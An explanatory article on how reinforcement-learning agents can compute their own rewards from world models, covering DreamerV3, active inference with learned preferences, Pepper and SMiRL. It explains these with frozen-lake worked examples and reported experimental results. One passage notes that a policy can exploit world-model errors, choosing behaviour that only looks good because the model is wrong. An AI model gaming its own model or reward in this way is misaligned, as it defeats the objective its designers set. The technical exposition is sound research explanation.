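# How an agent can learn its own reward function from its world model

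## Reward, world models and who sets the standard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, usually produced by a rule that a designer writes, such as a point for each ball won in a video game or a penalty each time a robot falls over. The rule has to represent everything the designer wants (the intended objective), and it can do so badly. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also tried self-supervised rewards, which the agent computes from its own experience and its own model of the world, with no score, label or demonstration from outside.

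### The reinforcement learning loop

At each time step the agent receives the current state of its environment, picks an action, and gets back a new state together with a reward. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives three steps later is worth 72.9 now. In many tasks, nearly every reward is zero, and the agent gets a nonzero reward only after a long run of good actions.

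The theory takes these numbers as given. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a well-posed problem needs only some bounded function from states to numbers, and that the mathematics does not depend on what computes it. He also warns that the agent is only the part that learns from reward, not the whole robot or animal. Everything else formally belongs to the environment, including a module inside the robot that computes its rewards. So an engineer can replace the designer's scoring rule with a different source of numbers without changing the learning algorithm.

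### The frozen lake

A grid of nine squares makes the loop concrete. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, adapted it from FrozenLake, a practice environment in OpenAI's Gym software. The squares run from 1 to 9, row by row:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 (goal or hole) |
| 7 | 8 (hole or goal) | 9 |

The agent starts each episode, or attempt at the task, on square 1. It can move left, right, up or down, and a move off the edge leaves it where it was. There is a Frisbee on the ice, which is the goal, and a hole. Either the goal is on square 8 and the hole on square 6, or the other way round. The episode ends when the agent enters one of these two squares or after 15 steps. Reaching the Frisbee earns a score of 100.

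Squares 6 and 8 are both three moves from the start, so the agent cannot use distance to tell which is the goal. Square 9 touches only 6 and 8, so the agent can never reach it. At every step the agent observes which square it is on and a score, which is positive at the goal, negative at the hole and neutral everywhere else. It cannot tell which of the two arrangements it is in until it reaches 6 or 8.

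### Planning inside a world model

A world model is a learned probability model of what an agent will observe next, given its history and actions. It lets the agent try out actions without taking them. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write it as a distribution p(s′, o′, r | s, a) over the next state, next observation and reward, given the present state s and an action a. Here s is a latent state, the model's compact internal summary of the situation, which the agent has to infer from observations. On the lake, s combines one of 9 squares with one of 2 arrangements, so there are 18 latent states. The agent can observe its square directly, but it can only assign probabilities to the two arrangements, starting at 50% each.

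When the observations are camera images, a neural network called the encoder turns them into a latent state, which is a list of numbers. A dynamics model then predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. It can use its own predictions as input, so it can predict many steps ahead without new images.

The planner imagines sequences of actions, adds up the predicted reward along each, and picks the sequence with the highest total. If the agent knows that the goal is at 8, it can predict without moving that "down, down, right" ends at the Frisbee and "right, right, down" ends in the hole. The known weakness is model error, because small mistakes in the dynamics compound over a long imagined sequence. Zidan and colleagues note that a policy can exploit these mistakes, choosing behaviour that looks good only because the model is wrong.

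A reward function assigns a value to every state. A planner uses the dynamics model to predict which states it can reach and the reward function to decide which of them are worth reaching. If every state has the same value, the planner has no reason to prefer one plan to another, even with a perfect dynamics model.

### Predicted, inferred and computed rewards

World models often contain a part that outputs rewards, and it is easy to mistake this for an agent making its own. The best-known case is DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, ran on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. The agent stores its experience, including the rewards that the environment paid out. Its latent state has two parts, a running memory h and a sampled code z, and a small network on top of them predicts the reward r. Training minimises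 −ln p(r | z, h), which penalises the model whenever it gave low probability to the reward that actually arrived. Two more networks then learn from imagined sequences. An actor chooses actions, and a value network estimates the return that lies beyond the 16 imagined steps. (DreamerV3 does no search when it acts; the imagining happens during training. All of the Dreamer agents up to DreamerV4 train their policies on imagined trajectories, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains in its overview of the family.)

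DreamerV3 was the first system to learn to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data. The rewards in its simulated experience were forecasts of a score that people had attached to the task. If they changed the scoring rule, the predictor would forecast the new score after retraining. Before any training, a randomly initialised predictor could output large rewards that did not exist, and Hafner and colleagues noticed that this delayed learning. They therefore set the predictor's output weights to zero at the start, so that it forecasts no reward until it has been trained on real ones.

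The terminology can obscure where the reward comes from. *MuDreamer* (2024), which presents a variant of Dreamer, describes the world model's training as self-supervised, even though the model learns to predict the environment's reward. The term is defensible for the training, since the recorded data supply the targets, but it would be wrong for the reward itself. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), which still treats DreamerV3 as representative of its type, comes closer to the real role of rewards by listing them among the "auxiliary signals" that the model predicts.

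People can also provide a reward without specifying it numerically. They demonstrate a task or say which of two behaviours they prefer, and an algorithm works out a reward function that would explain their demonstrations or choices. The agent then learns its reward, but from human judgement.

A formula computes a self-supervised reward from the agent's observations, its actions and the model it has fitted to them, without using an external score or human choices. The formula might measure how probable an outcome is under the model, how wrong the model's last prediction was, or how much the agent's actions influence what comes next.

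### Where a reward is computed and who sets its criterion

A reward computed inside the agent is not necessarily the agent's own. The standard way to classify rewards in this respect comes from *What is intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007), a typology of computational approaches to curiosity and related drives. *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior* (Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2025) restates it as two separate distinctions. A reward is internal if the agent computes it and external if the environment does. It is intrinsic if its criterion comes from the agent's own model and extrinsic if the criterion comes from outside the agent.

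Suppose a robot tries to keep its battery at 50%. It reads its own charge, compares it with 50% and computes a penalty. The reward is internal because all of this happens on board. But it is also extrinsic, because somebody chose the 50% target and nothing that happens to the robot will change it.

| Reward | Who or what computes it | Who or what sets the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Score in a video game | Environment | Designer |
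| Gap between battery charge and 50% | Agent | Designer |
| Gap between present sensations and those the agent has learned to expect | Agent | Agent's model |
| Information gained about the world | Agent | Agent's model |

Kim and colleagues leave the remaining combination, external and intrinsic, empty. They also distinguish homeostatic rewards, which encourage the agent to return to a reference point, from heterostatic ones, which encourage it to seek something new. The battery and familiar-sensation rewards are homeostatic, and information gain is heterostatic.

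This restatement differs slightly from the original idea. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of a child doing homework. A child who works to avoid punishment has an external, extrinsic motive. One who works towards a dream job has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. Only the child who enjoys the problems is intrinsically motivated. For machines, they borrow a test from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, under which a motivation is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information without regard to what they mean. "Look for surprising situations, whatever they are" meets this test, but "look for food" does not, because it presupposes that some sensor reading stands for food.

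A reward for battery charge isn't intrinsic on either account. A robot programmed to seek out its own prediction errors is a harder case, because in one sense its designer has set the criterion. Oudeyer and Kaplan would still count the motive as intrinsic because the formula ignores what the robot's inputs mean, and Kim and colleagues would because the agent's model supplies the numbers. In all of these methods, a person picks the formula and the agent determines which states get high or low reward. This gives the agent less control than the word "intrinsic" suggests, but it does give it some, since two robots with the same formula and different histories can end up pursuing different things.

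Writers on active inference, a theory in which an agent perceives and acts to make its observations fit its model, tend instead to distinguish rewards that belong to the environment from those that belong to the agent. In *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) say that rewards belong to the environment in reinforcement learning but to the agent in active inference, where it would pursue the same preferences anywhere. Barto's remark about what counts as "environment" considerably weakens this contrast. So does Kim and colleagues' observation that active inference agents usually receive their preferences in fixed form, which puts them in the same row as the battery.

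### Log-probability as a reward

The simplest way to get a reward out of a probability model is to take a logarithm. The surprise of an outcome o is

S(o) = −log P(o)

An outcome that was certain has a surprise of zero, and surprise grows without limit as the probability shrinks. With the sign reversed, the same quantity can serve as a reward, r(o) = log P(o), which is highest for the most probable outcome. Suppose there are three outcomes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat:

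| Outcome | Probability | Surprise | Reward | Reward + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.36 | −0.36 | 2.64 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.61 | −1.61 | 1.39 |
| C | 0.1 | 2.30 | −2.30 | 0.70 |

All the rewards are negative, but this does no harm. Adding 3 to each makes them positive without changing the differences: A is ahead of B by 1.25 nats in both columns, and B is ahead of C by 0.69. Choices under uncertainty stay the same too. A plan that leads to A or C with equal chance has an expected reward of −1.33, against −1.61 for a plan that leads to B for certain. After the addition, the figures are 1.67 and 1.39, so the first plan is still ahead by 0.28. This is why Sajid and colleagues say that log-preferences are defined only up to an additive constant. The softmax function recovers the probabilities by exponentiating each reward and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which cancels the constant.

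The argument assumes that all plans have the same number of steps. Adding 3 per step gives 15 to a five-step plan and 30 to a ten-step plan, so if plans could stop early, the constant would favour the longer ones. This problem does not arise in the lake example if the planner imagines sequences of equal length, because an agent that reaches square 6 or 8 stays there for the remaining imagined steps. Unlike adding a constant, doubling every reward makes the preferences more extreme. The ranking stays the same, but the softmax then returns roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

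P(o) can be hard to compute. The model gives the probability of an observation under each latent state, so the agent has to multiply each of these by the probability of that state and add up the results. On the lake the sum has 18 terms. With images the sum is usually infeasible to compute, so agents instead use the variational free energy, which they can compute and which is never smaller than the surprise.

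The sign of the reward is also a choice. Oudeyer and Kaplan's typology includes a reward of 1 − P(o), up to a constant factor, which gives 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 for A, B and C. This reverses their order, so the agent now seeks out observations to which its model assigns low probability.

Maximising log P also differs from matching P. An agent that only maximises log P and can choose freely will produce outcome A every time, for an average reward of −0.36. An agent that produces A, B and C in the proportions 70, 20 and 10 gets a lower average reward, −0.80, but matches P exactly. Sajid and colleagues classify active inference as matching, so its planning score, the expected free energy, includes more than log P.

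If P is the model's forecast, the agent earns reward for whatever it already expected. Active inference therefore plans with a separate distribution, the prior preference, which gives high probability to the outcomes the agent is meant to bring about. For one of their frozen-lake agents, Sajid and colleagues wrote this distribution by hand, with a log-preference of 4 nats for the rewarding outcome (the goal) and −4 for the unrewarding one (the hole). This makes the goal e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable as the hole under the prior preference. The agent computes its reward internally from a probability, with no reward function in the usual sense. But both values came from the experimenters, as did the 50% for the battery. To have its own criterion, the agent would have to learn the distribution from its experience on the lake.

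## Learning preferences by counting what happens

The simplest way for an agent to learn a prior preference is to count the outcomes it meets. It turns the counts into probabilities and plans as if the frequent outcomes were the ones it should bring about. When Sajid and colleagues tried this on the frozen lake, some agents learned to fetch the Frisbee and others learned to head for the hole. The preference is only one part of the score an active inference agent gives a plan. The other parts lead even an agent that prefers nothing to go near the hole.

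### Expected free energy

For each plan, meaning a fixed sequence of actions, the agent imagines what would follow and computes the expected free energy, G. A lower G means a better plan. In slightly simplified notation, Mazzaglia and colleagues write it with three terms:

G = −E[ln Q(s|o) − ln Q(s)] − E[ln Q(θ|s,o) − ln Q(θ)] − E[ln P*(o)]

E is an average over the futures the world model predicts under the plan. Q(s) is the agent's belief about the latent state before it sees the next observation o, and Q(s|o) is its belief afterwards, so the first term is the information it expects to gain about that state. The second term is the information it expects to gain about θ, the parameters of the world model, and is large when the agent is still unsure how the world works. In the third term, P* is the prior preference, and its expected logarithm serves as the reward.

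On the lake, the agent with hand-written preferences starts by giving each arrangement a 50% probability. Its log-preference is 4 nats for the goal and −4 for the hole, and we can set the neutral score to 0. It already knows how moves work, so the second term is close to zero. We count only the last step of each plan here. A plan that ends on square 8 leads to the goal or the hole with equal chance, so its expected log-preference is ½ × 4 + ½ × (−4) = 0. Either result reveals the arrangement, which reduces the agent's uncertainty from ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to 0, so G is −0.69. A plan that stays on the safe squares gives the agent no information and has a G of 0. On its first attempt, the agent therefore heads for square 6 or 8 purely for the information. On the second attempt it knows where the Frisbee is, so the plan that leads there has a G of −4 and the plan that leads to the hole has a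 G of 4.

Preferences can also outweigh the information term. Sajid and colleagues made some agents dislike the hole without liking the goal. These agents avoided both squares, so they scored zero and used up all 15 moves. The experimenters converted a penalty of 100 into a log-preference of −ln 5, or −1.61, so in the formula a visit to square 8 has an expected log-preference of −0.80. The 0.69 nats of information are too few to offset this.

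In the standard scheme, the agent chooses a plan at random, with probability proportional to e^(−G/β). The temperature β controls how strongly it favours plans with lower G. With β = 1, the agent's first attempt is twice as likely to be the trip to square 8 as any single plan that stays on safe ice.

The same score has a second form, which is more useful for comparing active inference with reward maximisation. Leaving the parameters aside,

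G = D[Q(o)‖P*(o)] + E[H(P(o|s))]

The first term, usually called risk, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of outcomes the agent predicts, Q, and the distribution it prefers, P. The divergence D[Q‖P] is the sum of Q ln(Q/P) over all outcomes, and is zero only when the two are identical. The second term, ambiguity, is the uncertainty that would remain about the observation even if the agent knew the state. It is high in a dark room and practically zero on the lake, where each latent state produces a definite square and score. Log-preferences of 4, 0 and −4 correspond to probabilities of about 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003. With these preferences, the risk is 3.33 nats for the trip to square 8 and 4.02 for staying put, a difference of 0.69, as before.

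### Matching a distribution and maximising its logarithm

The divergence splits into two parts:

D[Q‖P*] = −H(Q) − E[ln P*(o)]

An agent that maximises log-preference optimises only the second part. An agent that matches its preferred distribution also favours a higher H(Q), the entropy, or spread, of the outcomes it expects. In the earlier example, where A, B and C have preferences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, producing all three in those proportions has an entropy of 0.80 nats. This cancels the average log-preference of −0.80, so the divergence is zero. Producing A every time gives a divergence of 0.36.

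Whether an agent matches depends on how it chooses among plans. If each plan leads to one certain outcome, the entropy is zero and the divergences for A, B and C are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30. An agent that always takes the lowest score will then produce A every time, just like a maximiser. An agent that samples its plans with probability proportional to e^(−G) will produce A, B and C 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. So in a predictable world the matching comes from the sampling, and the formula alone does not guarantee it.

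In an unpredictable world, the entropy part can mislead the agent. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) trained agents to cross a 3 × 3 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. The agents had to learn what their moves did. Of the 256 possible four-move plans, 6 reach the goal. Agents with one fixed preference for the goal square came to rate some failing plans above successful ones. They had seldom tried these failing plans and could not predict their results.

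For example, suppose the preference puts 0.9 on the goal square and 0.0125 on each of the other eight. A familiar plan that reaches the goal on its fourth move spends three steps on squares that the agent knows are not the goal. The penalty is 4.38 nats for each of those steps and 0.11 for the last, or 13.25 in total. An unfamiliar plan that seems equally likely to lead to any square has a penalty of 1.71 nats per step, or 6.84 in total, so the agent favors it over the plan that reaches the goal. Without the entropy part, the unfamiliar plan's penalty would be 15.63, and the agent would favor the familiar one.

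Most of the agents reached the goal anyway. They summed the probabilities of all the plans that called for a given action, so one overrated plan rarely determined what they did. The share of agents that reached the goal dropped sharply around episode 50, but it was at least 60% in most of the rest of the 200 episodes. Torresan and colleagues also see the effect as partly useful, because it pushes agents to try plans they know little about.

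Active inference and reinforcement learning differ less here than their terminology suggests. Sajid and colleagues call the distinction false in one sense, because a reward function can be read as a log-preference and vice versa. When they gave the same goals to an active inference agent and a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, which keeps probabilities over possible rewards and transitions, the two scored 99.52 and 99.77 respectively. Torresan and colleagues cite a proof by Da Costa and colleagues that minimising expected free energy maximises reward when the agent plans recursively over a finite horizon.

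### Whether curiosity follows from the theory

Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021) that exploration does not automatically follow from extending free energy minimisation into the future, so somebody has to choose a formula that contains it. Supporters of active inference often present the information terms as a consequence of minimising free energy, unlike the exploration bonuses that reinforcement learning researchers add by hand.

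The same three researchers proposed an alternative formula that subtracts the ambiguity term from G. Sajid and colleagues reply in a footnote that agents using it would be less averse to ambiguity and would not seek information. They keep the term because they want to model curious agents.

The first half of this reply is right, but the second does not follow from the paper's equations. Without the ambiguity term, G is just the divergence, which rewards the entropy of the predicted outcomes. That entropy equals the expected information about the state plus the ambiguity, so the alternative agent would still seek information but would also be drawn to noise. On the lake, where ambiguity is practically zero, both formulas rank every plan the same way.

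Sajid and colleagues also concede that their general argument for minimising expected free energy does not determine the formula. They choose this one because it produces both exploration and goal-seeking. This grants much of the criticism, because it means the agent's curiosity is a design choice, though a sensible one.

### The counting rule

To learn P* instead of writing it by hand, the agent needs a way to represent its uncertainty about what P* is. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability density to every possible list of outcome probabilities. For three outcomes the density is proportional to

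p₁^(α₁−1) × p₂^(α₂−1) × p₃^(α₃−1)

The α's are positive numbers called counts. If all three are 1, every exponent is zero and every list of probabilities is equally likely. When outcome 1 occurs, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by p₁, which raises α₁ by one. Learning therefore consists of adding:

1. Start with the same count for every outcome.
2. Plan with the current preferences, and act.
3. Add one to the count of the outcome that occurred.
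4. Work out the new preferences and plan again.

Suppose the agent starts with counts of (1, 1, 1) for hole, goal and neutral, then falls into the hole five times. The counts become (6, 1, 1).

| Outcome | Count | Mean probability | Log of the mean | Mean of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole | 6 | 0.75 | −0.29 | −0.31 |
| Goal | 1 | 0.125 | −2.08 | −2.59 |
| Neutral | 1 | 0.125 | −2.08 | −2.59 |

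The mean probability of an outcome is its count divided by the total count. If an agent plugs this mean directly into the planning score, it prefers the hole to the goal by ln 0.75 − ln 0.125 = ln 6, or 1.79 nats. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) uses this plug-in mean for the parameters of a world model.

The other option is to average the logarithm itself over the Dirichlet distribution. The result is ψ(αᵢ) − ψ(α₁ + α₂ + α₃), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For whole numbers the difference between two values of ψ is a short sum, so the gap between hole and goal is

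ψ(6) − ψ(1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28 nats

This gap is larger because the average includes the possibility that the goal's true probability is almost zero, where the logarithm is very negative. With more falls, the difference between the two methods settles at about 0.58 nats, as long as the goal's count stays at 1. At β = 1, an agent choosing between a sure route to the hole and a sure route to the goal would pick the hole 6 times as often under the first method and 9.8 times as often under the second.

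The hole's negative score does not affect how the rule works. "Negative" is the experimenters' name for one of three observations, and falling into the hole raises the count for that observation just as reaching the Frisbee would raise the count for "positive".

The agent's learned preferences also depend on how it counts observations. Sajid and colleagues' agents learned a separate preference for each time step, so the example above describes the fourth observation of an episode, after three moves. If the agent pooled its observations across time steps and stopped counting when it fell, each episode would add three neutral scores and one negative one. After five falls, the counts would be 16 for neutral and 6 for the hole, so the agent would prefer safe ice.

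Matching and maximising also lead an agent to learn different preferences. A maximiser with counts of (6, 1, 1) goes to the hole every time, and after 100 more episodes its mean preference for the hole is 0.98. A matching agent with the same counts produces outcomes in proportion to them, so its preference for the hole may drift up or down but stays at 0.75 on average.

Active inference agents normally learn their world models by counting which observations go with which states, and which states follow which actions. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) explains how this gives the agent a reason to explore, since an observation teaches it most about the parts of the model where the counts are small. A drawback, described in *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025), is that beliefs learned this way become increasingly entrenched unless old counts decay.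 Preferences learned by counting have the same drawback.

### Hole-seekers and Frisbee-seekers

Sajid and colleagues first tested how agents behave on the lake with fixed preferences or none. They ran five kinds of agent 200 times each, for 500 episodes per run. The goal stayed on square 6 in one version, and in the other the experimenters swapped the goal and the hole five times. Reaching the goal, a Frisbee, earns 100 points, so the average score is also the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached it.

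| Agent | Goal stays in place | Goal and hole swap |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Q-learning, random actions fading out | 80.44 | 65.13 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Active inference, hand-written preferences | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Active inference, no preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

Q-learning is a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state without a world model. After each swap, the active inference agent that had preferences recovered within one episode, because its world model already contained both arrangements and it only had to infer which one applied. The reinforcement learning agents had no variable for the arrangement in their models. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a more elaborate Bayesian agent might perform equally well, so the results in the right-hand column are mainly evidence that having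 the right world model helps.

The agent without preferences went to the goal about half the time and the hole about half the time, as expected from the information term, since both squares reveal the arrangement equally well. After a few episodes on an unchanging lake it has nothing left to learn, and Sajid and colleagues expect its behaviour to lose its purpose. In a separate test with 100 agents and 100 episodes each, agents without preferences averaged 44.00 points and 8.67 moves, so some episodes probably ended at neither square.

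The next experiments started from flat counts. In the first, which Sajid and colleagues ran 15 times, the agent had no preferences and learned only which observations go with which states. It explored efficiently, going from square 1 to 2, 3 and 6 in its first episode without revisiting a square, and taking new routes in the next four.

The experimenters then let the agent learn only preferences, and ran this set-up 10 times. In some runs, the agent happened to meet the hole first and kept falling in, and it built up a strong preference for the hole at the fourth time step. In others, it kept finding the Frisbee and came to prefer that. The experimenters do not report how many runs went each way. The agents had the same learning rule and the same flat starting counts, and differed only in what had happened to them.

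In the last experiment, again with 10 runs, the agent learned the observations and the preferences together. At first every square was attractive because the agent had something to learn there. As its uncertainty fell, the preference took over, and after five trials it went straight to the hole. (One passage describes the learned preference as being for the goal, although it refers to the same plot as the passage on the hole.)

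Sajid and colleagues present their small simulations as an illustration of the concepts, and they report no success rates or confidence intervals for the agents with learned preferences. The runs show that the counting rule can produce a preference for the hole even when the code and the agent's model of the lake are correct, but they provide little evidence of how often this would happen.

### Pepper and the grey walls

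An agent that sees camera images needs something to count other than the three scores. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) applies the rule to a neural world model, in a method called Pepper. Pepper builds on the code of DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. The encoder turns each image into discrete codes, and Pepper can count how often each code occurs. The frozen-lake version has 50 code variables with 64 possible values each.

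The world model first learned from exploration, with no preferences involved. The paper's appendix lists the exploration method as Plan2Explore, which sends the agent to places where several copies of a model disagree, but the main text describes random actions. The experimenters then froze all the network weights, so only the counts could change over the next 50 episodes, and any change in behaviour had to come from the preferences. The agent imagined random action sequences up to 15 steps long and chose the one with the best expected free energy. After each episode, it added what it had encountered, scaled by a learning rate, to its counts.

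One version learned preferences over latent states (the codes), and the other learned preferences over the reward signal, which the agent treated as one more observation with no value attached. The main test was a 16 × 16 frozen lake with holes, a goal and a sub-goal. The experimenters ran 10 agents at each of five volatility levels, rearranging the map never (0%), every 40 steps (25%), every 20 steps (50%), every 10 steps (75%) or at every step (100%).

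Exploration is measured by the Hausdorff distance between the agent's paths in different episodes. This is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other, so identical paths have a distance of 0. On the small lake, the paths 1–2–3 and 1–4–7 have a distance of 2, because square 3 is two squares from the nearest point on the other path.

When agents learned preferences over latent states, their exploration followed an inverted U as the map changed more often. On an unchanging map, they stayed within a small patch and became ever more confident that they preferred it. With more frequent changes, they kept meeting unfamiliar states, so their counts spread out and they explored more, with a peak at 50%. At 100%, they went back to repeating themselves. They had acquired two favourite locations and walked to the nearer one, however the map changed.

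Part of the rise may be due to the agents' starting points, since different starting points alone make paths differ. Each agent always started from the same place on the unchanging map, but started somewhere new in each episode on the changing maps. This cannot explain the fall at 100%, where the starting points also varied. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to disregard the constant changes as noise. To examine this, they compared the model's estimates of the latent state before and after it saw each new image, and found that the later estimates varied more. They attribute the extra variance to the map changing after every step, and believe that it turned the agents from exploring back to satisfying their preferences.

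Preferences over rewards did not produce the same curve. There were only four reward categories, and neutral tiles covered most of the map, so the neutral count grew fastest whatever the experimenters did. Because this is the same pooling problem as before, the researchers recommend using a rich set of categories to let distinct preferences emerge. They also tried a version that discards its counts after five episodes. Those agents unlearned old preferences and explored at every level of volatility, and the curve rose roughly linearly instead of forming an inverted U.

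The second environment was a three-dimensional room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles, which the agent saw as images of 32 × 32 pixels. Every 10 steps, the floor alternated between its original pattern and a random one. Three agents spent 50 episodes of 200 steps there. With both versions of Pepper, they developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls. An agent that started next to a wall stayed where it was.

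Sajid, Tigas and colleagues attribute this to how quickly counts for the walls built up, the small number of possible states, and a world model that predicted the room well. The model's accuracy helped make the preference for walls so easy to satisfy, so a better world model would not have removed it.

They acknowledge a limitation: "By not specifying an extrinsic reward function we forego control over the agent's behaviour." They call the reward function the only clear way for a designer to tell the agent what to do, so they consider Pepper unsuitable for autonomous vehicles and other applications that need control. Using it there, they add, would require the agent to learn precise preferences under supervision. The reward would then be less self-supervised.

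### Whether a hole-seeking agent has failed

Sajid, Ball and colleagues don't consider the hole-seeking lake agent broken, although someone who built it to fetch Frisbees would. They accept that hidden motives are undesirable if the problem is to maximise a reward that somebody has specified. But in their view active inference addresses a different problem, how an agent maintains a coherent way of life and persists over time. By that standard, an agent succeeds if it learns a consistent set of behaviours and keeps to it. They also argue that an agent learns to prefer outcomes it can achieve, and that this makes it viable in its environment.

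Torresan and colleagues take a view closer to the engineer's. They treat specifying preferences as equivalent to designing a reward function, and say that agents need a signal that guides them towards what their designers built them to achieve, a standard the hole-seeker fails to meet.

Both sides can agree about everything the agent does, because they apply different standards. But consistency is a very weak standard. The hole-seeker, the Frisbee-seeker and the agent facing a grey wall all meet it, so it gives a designer no reason to prefer one.

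The argument from viability has a more specific problem on the lake. A living animal has some reason to treat frequent outcomes as safe, since an outcome that killed it could not become frequent. The simulated agent can fall into the hole five times only because the experimenters put it back on square 1 after each fall, so the count is not evidence about survival.

### Learned preferences since Pepper

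Counting has not become the usual way to set preferences. In December 2025, Torresan and colleagues wrote that active inference agents generally cannot learn what they should do, so someone has to specify the preference distribution in advance. They cite two exceptions, Pepper and a method that learns preferences from experts. They leave Dirichlet learning of preferences to future research.

A recent alternative sets one high-level reward from outside and lets the agent learn how to prioritize its objectives. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an agent in a simulated world has three competing objectives: achievement, energy and safety. The researchers first train one network to act under any given weighting of the three, then freeze it. A second network learns which weighting to use in each state through ordinary reinforcement learning,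 with long-term survival as its only reward. The agent can put energy first early on and switch to achievement once it can no longer replenish its energy. It outperformed the fixed weightings that the researchers tested.

This method uses neither active inference nor counting. The researchers choose survival as the goal, so the top-level criterion is extrinsic even though the agent learns the weights. But the survival goal gives the agent a reason to avoid harmful states, which the lake agent lacked. If falling into a hole shortened the agent's life, the second network would receive less reward for any weighting that led there, however familiar the hole had become.

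## Rewarding familiar sensations

Counting works when observations fall into a small number of categories. A robot's joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so to measure how familiar they are, an agent has to fit a density model, a probability model that gives high values to readings close to many earlier ones. If the agent's reward is the logarithm of that value, it will act to keep its sensations familiar. The agent also keeps refitting the model to new readings, so its actions change its future rewards.

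### Surprise-minimising reinforcement learning

The best-known method of this kind is surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, which Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, based on the idea that living things survive by keeping an orderly niche in a disorderly world. At each time step the agent goes through four operations:

1. It observes the new state s.
2. It computes the reward r = log p(s), using a density with parameters θ that it fitted to the earlier states of the same episode.
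3. It adds s to its record and refits the density, which changes θ.
4. It chooses its next action on the basis of s, the new θ and the number of steps so far, t.

At the end of the episode the agent discards the record and keeps the policy, which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm then improves. (Pepper, by contrast, carries its counts over from one episode to the next.)

The density can be very simple. For the video game Tetris, Berseth and colleagues used one number per square of the board, θᵢ, the share of past moments at which a block filled that square. With sᵢ = 1 for a filled square and 0 for an empty one, the reward is the sum over all squares of

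sᵢ ln θᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) ln(1 − θᵢ)

For robots they used a normal distribution for each reading, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. Up to a constant, the reward is then the sum of

−ln σᵢ − (sᵢ − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²

The first part favours a narrow spread, so halving σᵢ adds 0.69 nats for a reading at the mean. The second part penalises readings far from the mean.

The average surprise of the states an agent visits is at least their entropy, and equals it when the density is accurate. An agent that reduces its total surprise therefore lowers an upper bound on the entropy of its future states.

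### Why the density joins the state

Reinforcement learning algorithms normally assume that the same action in the same situation always gives the same reward, apart from chance. A reward that depends on the agent's history breaks this assumption. Suppose a SMiRL agent on the frozen lake starts with a count of one for each of the nine squares and adds one for square 1, where it begins. If it keeps pushing against the edge and stays put, its first three rewards are ln(2/10), ln(3/11) and ln(4/12), or −1.61, −1.30 and −1.10, even though the square and the move are the same each time. An algorithm given only the square would have to average over all the histories that could have led there, and that average would shift whenever the policy changed.

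Adding θ to the state solves this, because the reward is then a fixed function of the policy's inputs. The policy also needs t, which determines how far one new reading moves the density. If 90% of past readings were 1, a 0 lowers that share to 82% after 10 readings, but only to 89% after 100.

With θ in the state, the agent can also plan for changes in what it will find familiar. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter. The inside is unfamiliar at first, but the shelter then keeps out the weather, so the robot sees much the same thing every day. They tested this kind of planning in a maze called HauntedHouse, where enemies chase the agent but cannot follow it into a safe room. The doors on the way change position each episode, so looking for them is surprising. The trained agent accepted more surprise early in the episode in return for much less later. However,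 it learned to do this only after the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places, because SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to find the room.

For some of the image and robot tasks, the researchers first compressed the state with an encoder, which they kept training as the agent learned. The policy does not see the encoder's parameters, so the reward function again changes in a way the policy can't observe. They found that this did no harm in practice, and on several tasks the agents learned faster.

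### Tetris, fireballs and falling robots

The Tetris board was 4 squares wide and 10 high, with pieces of three squares each. After 3,000 epochs of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and no longer lost, doing as well as an agent trained on an explicit penalty for losing. Filled rows disappear, so clearing them keeps the board nearly empty and therefore predictable. Two novelty-seeking methods got worse as training went on, because they built increasingly varied piles.

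In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the agent learned to dodge fireballs, whose explosions are rare and change much of the image. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, and to stay on a pedestal while the simulation pushed it and threw boxes at it. On a treadmill moving backwards at 1 metre per second, it learned to jump forward, but it learned to walk well only with an added novelty reward. The two rewards can coexist because the novelty reward compares a state with everything the agent has seen, while SMiRL compares it with the current episode.

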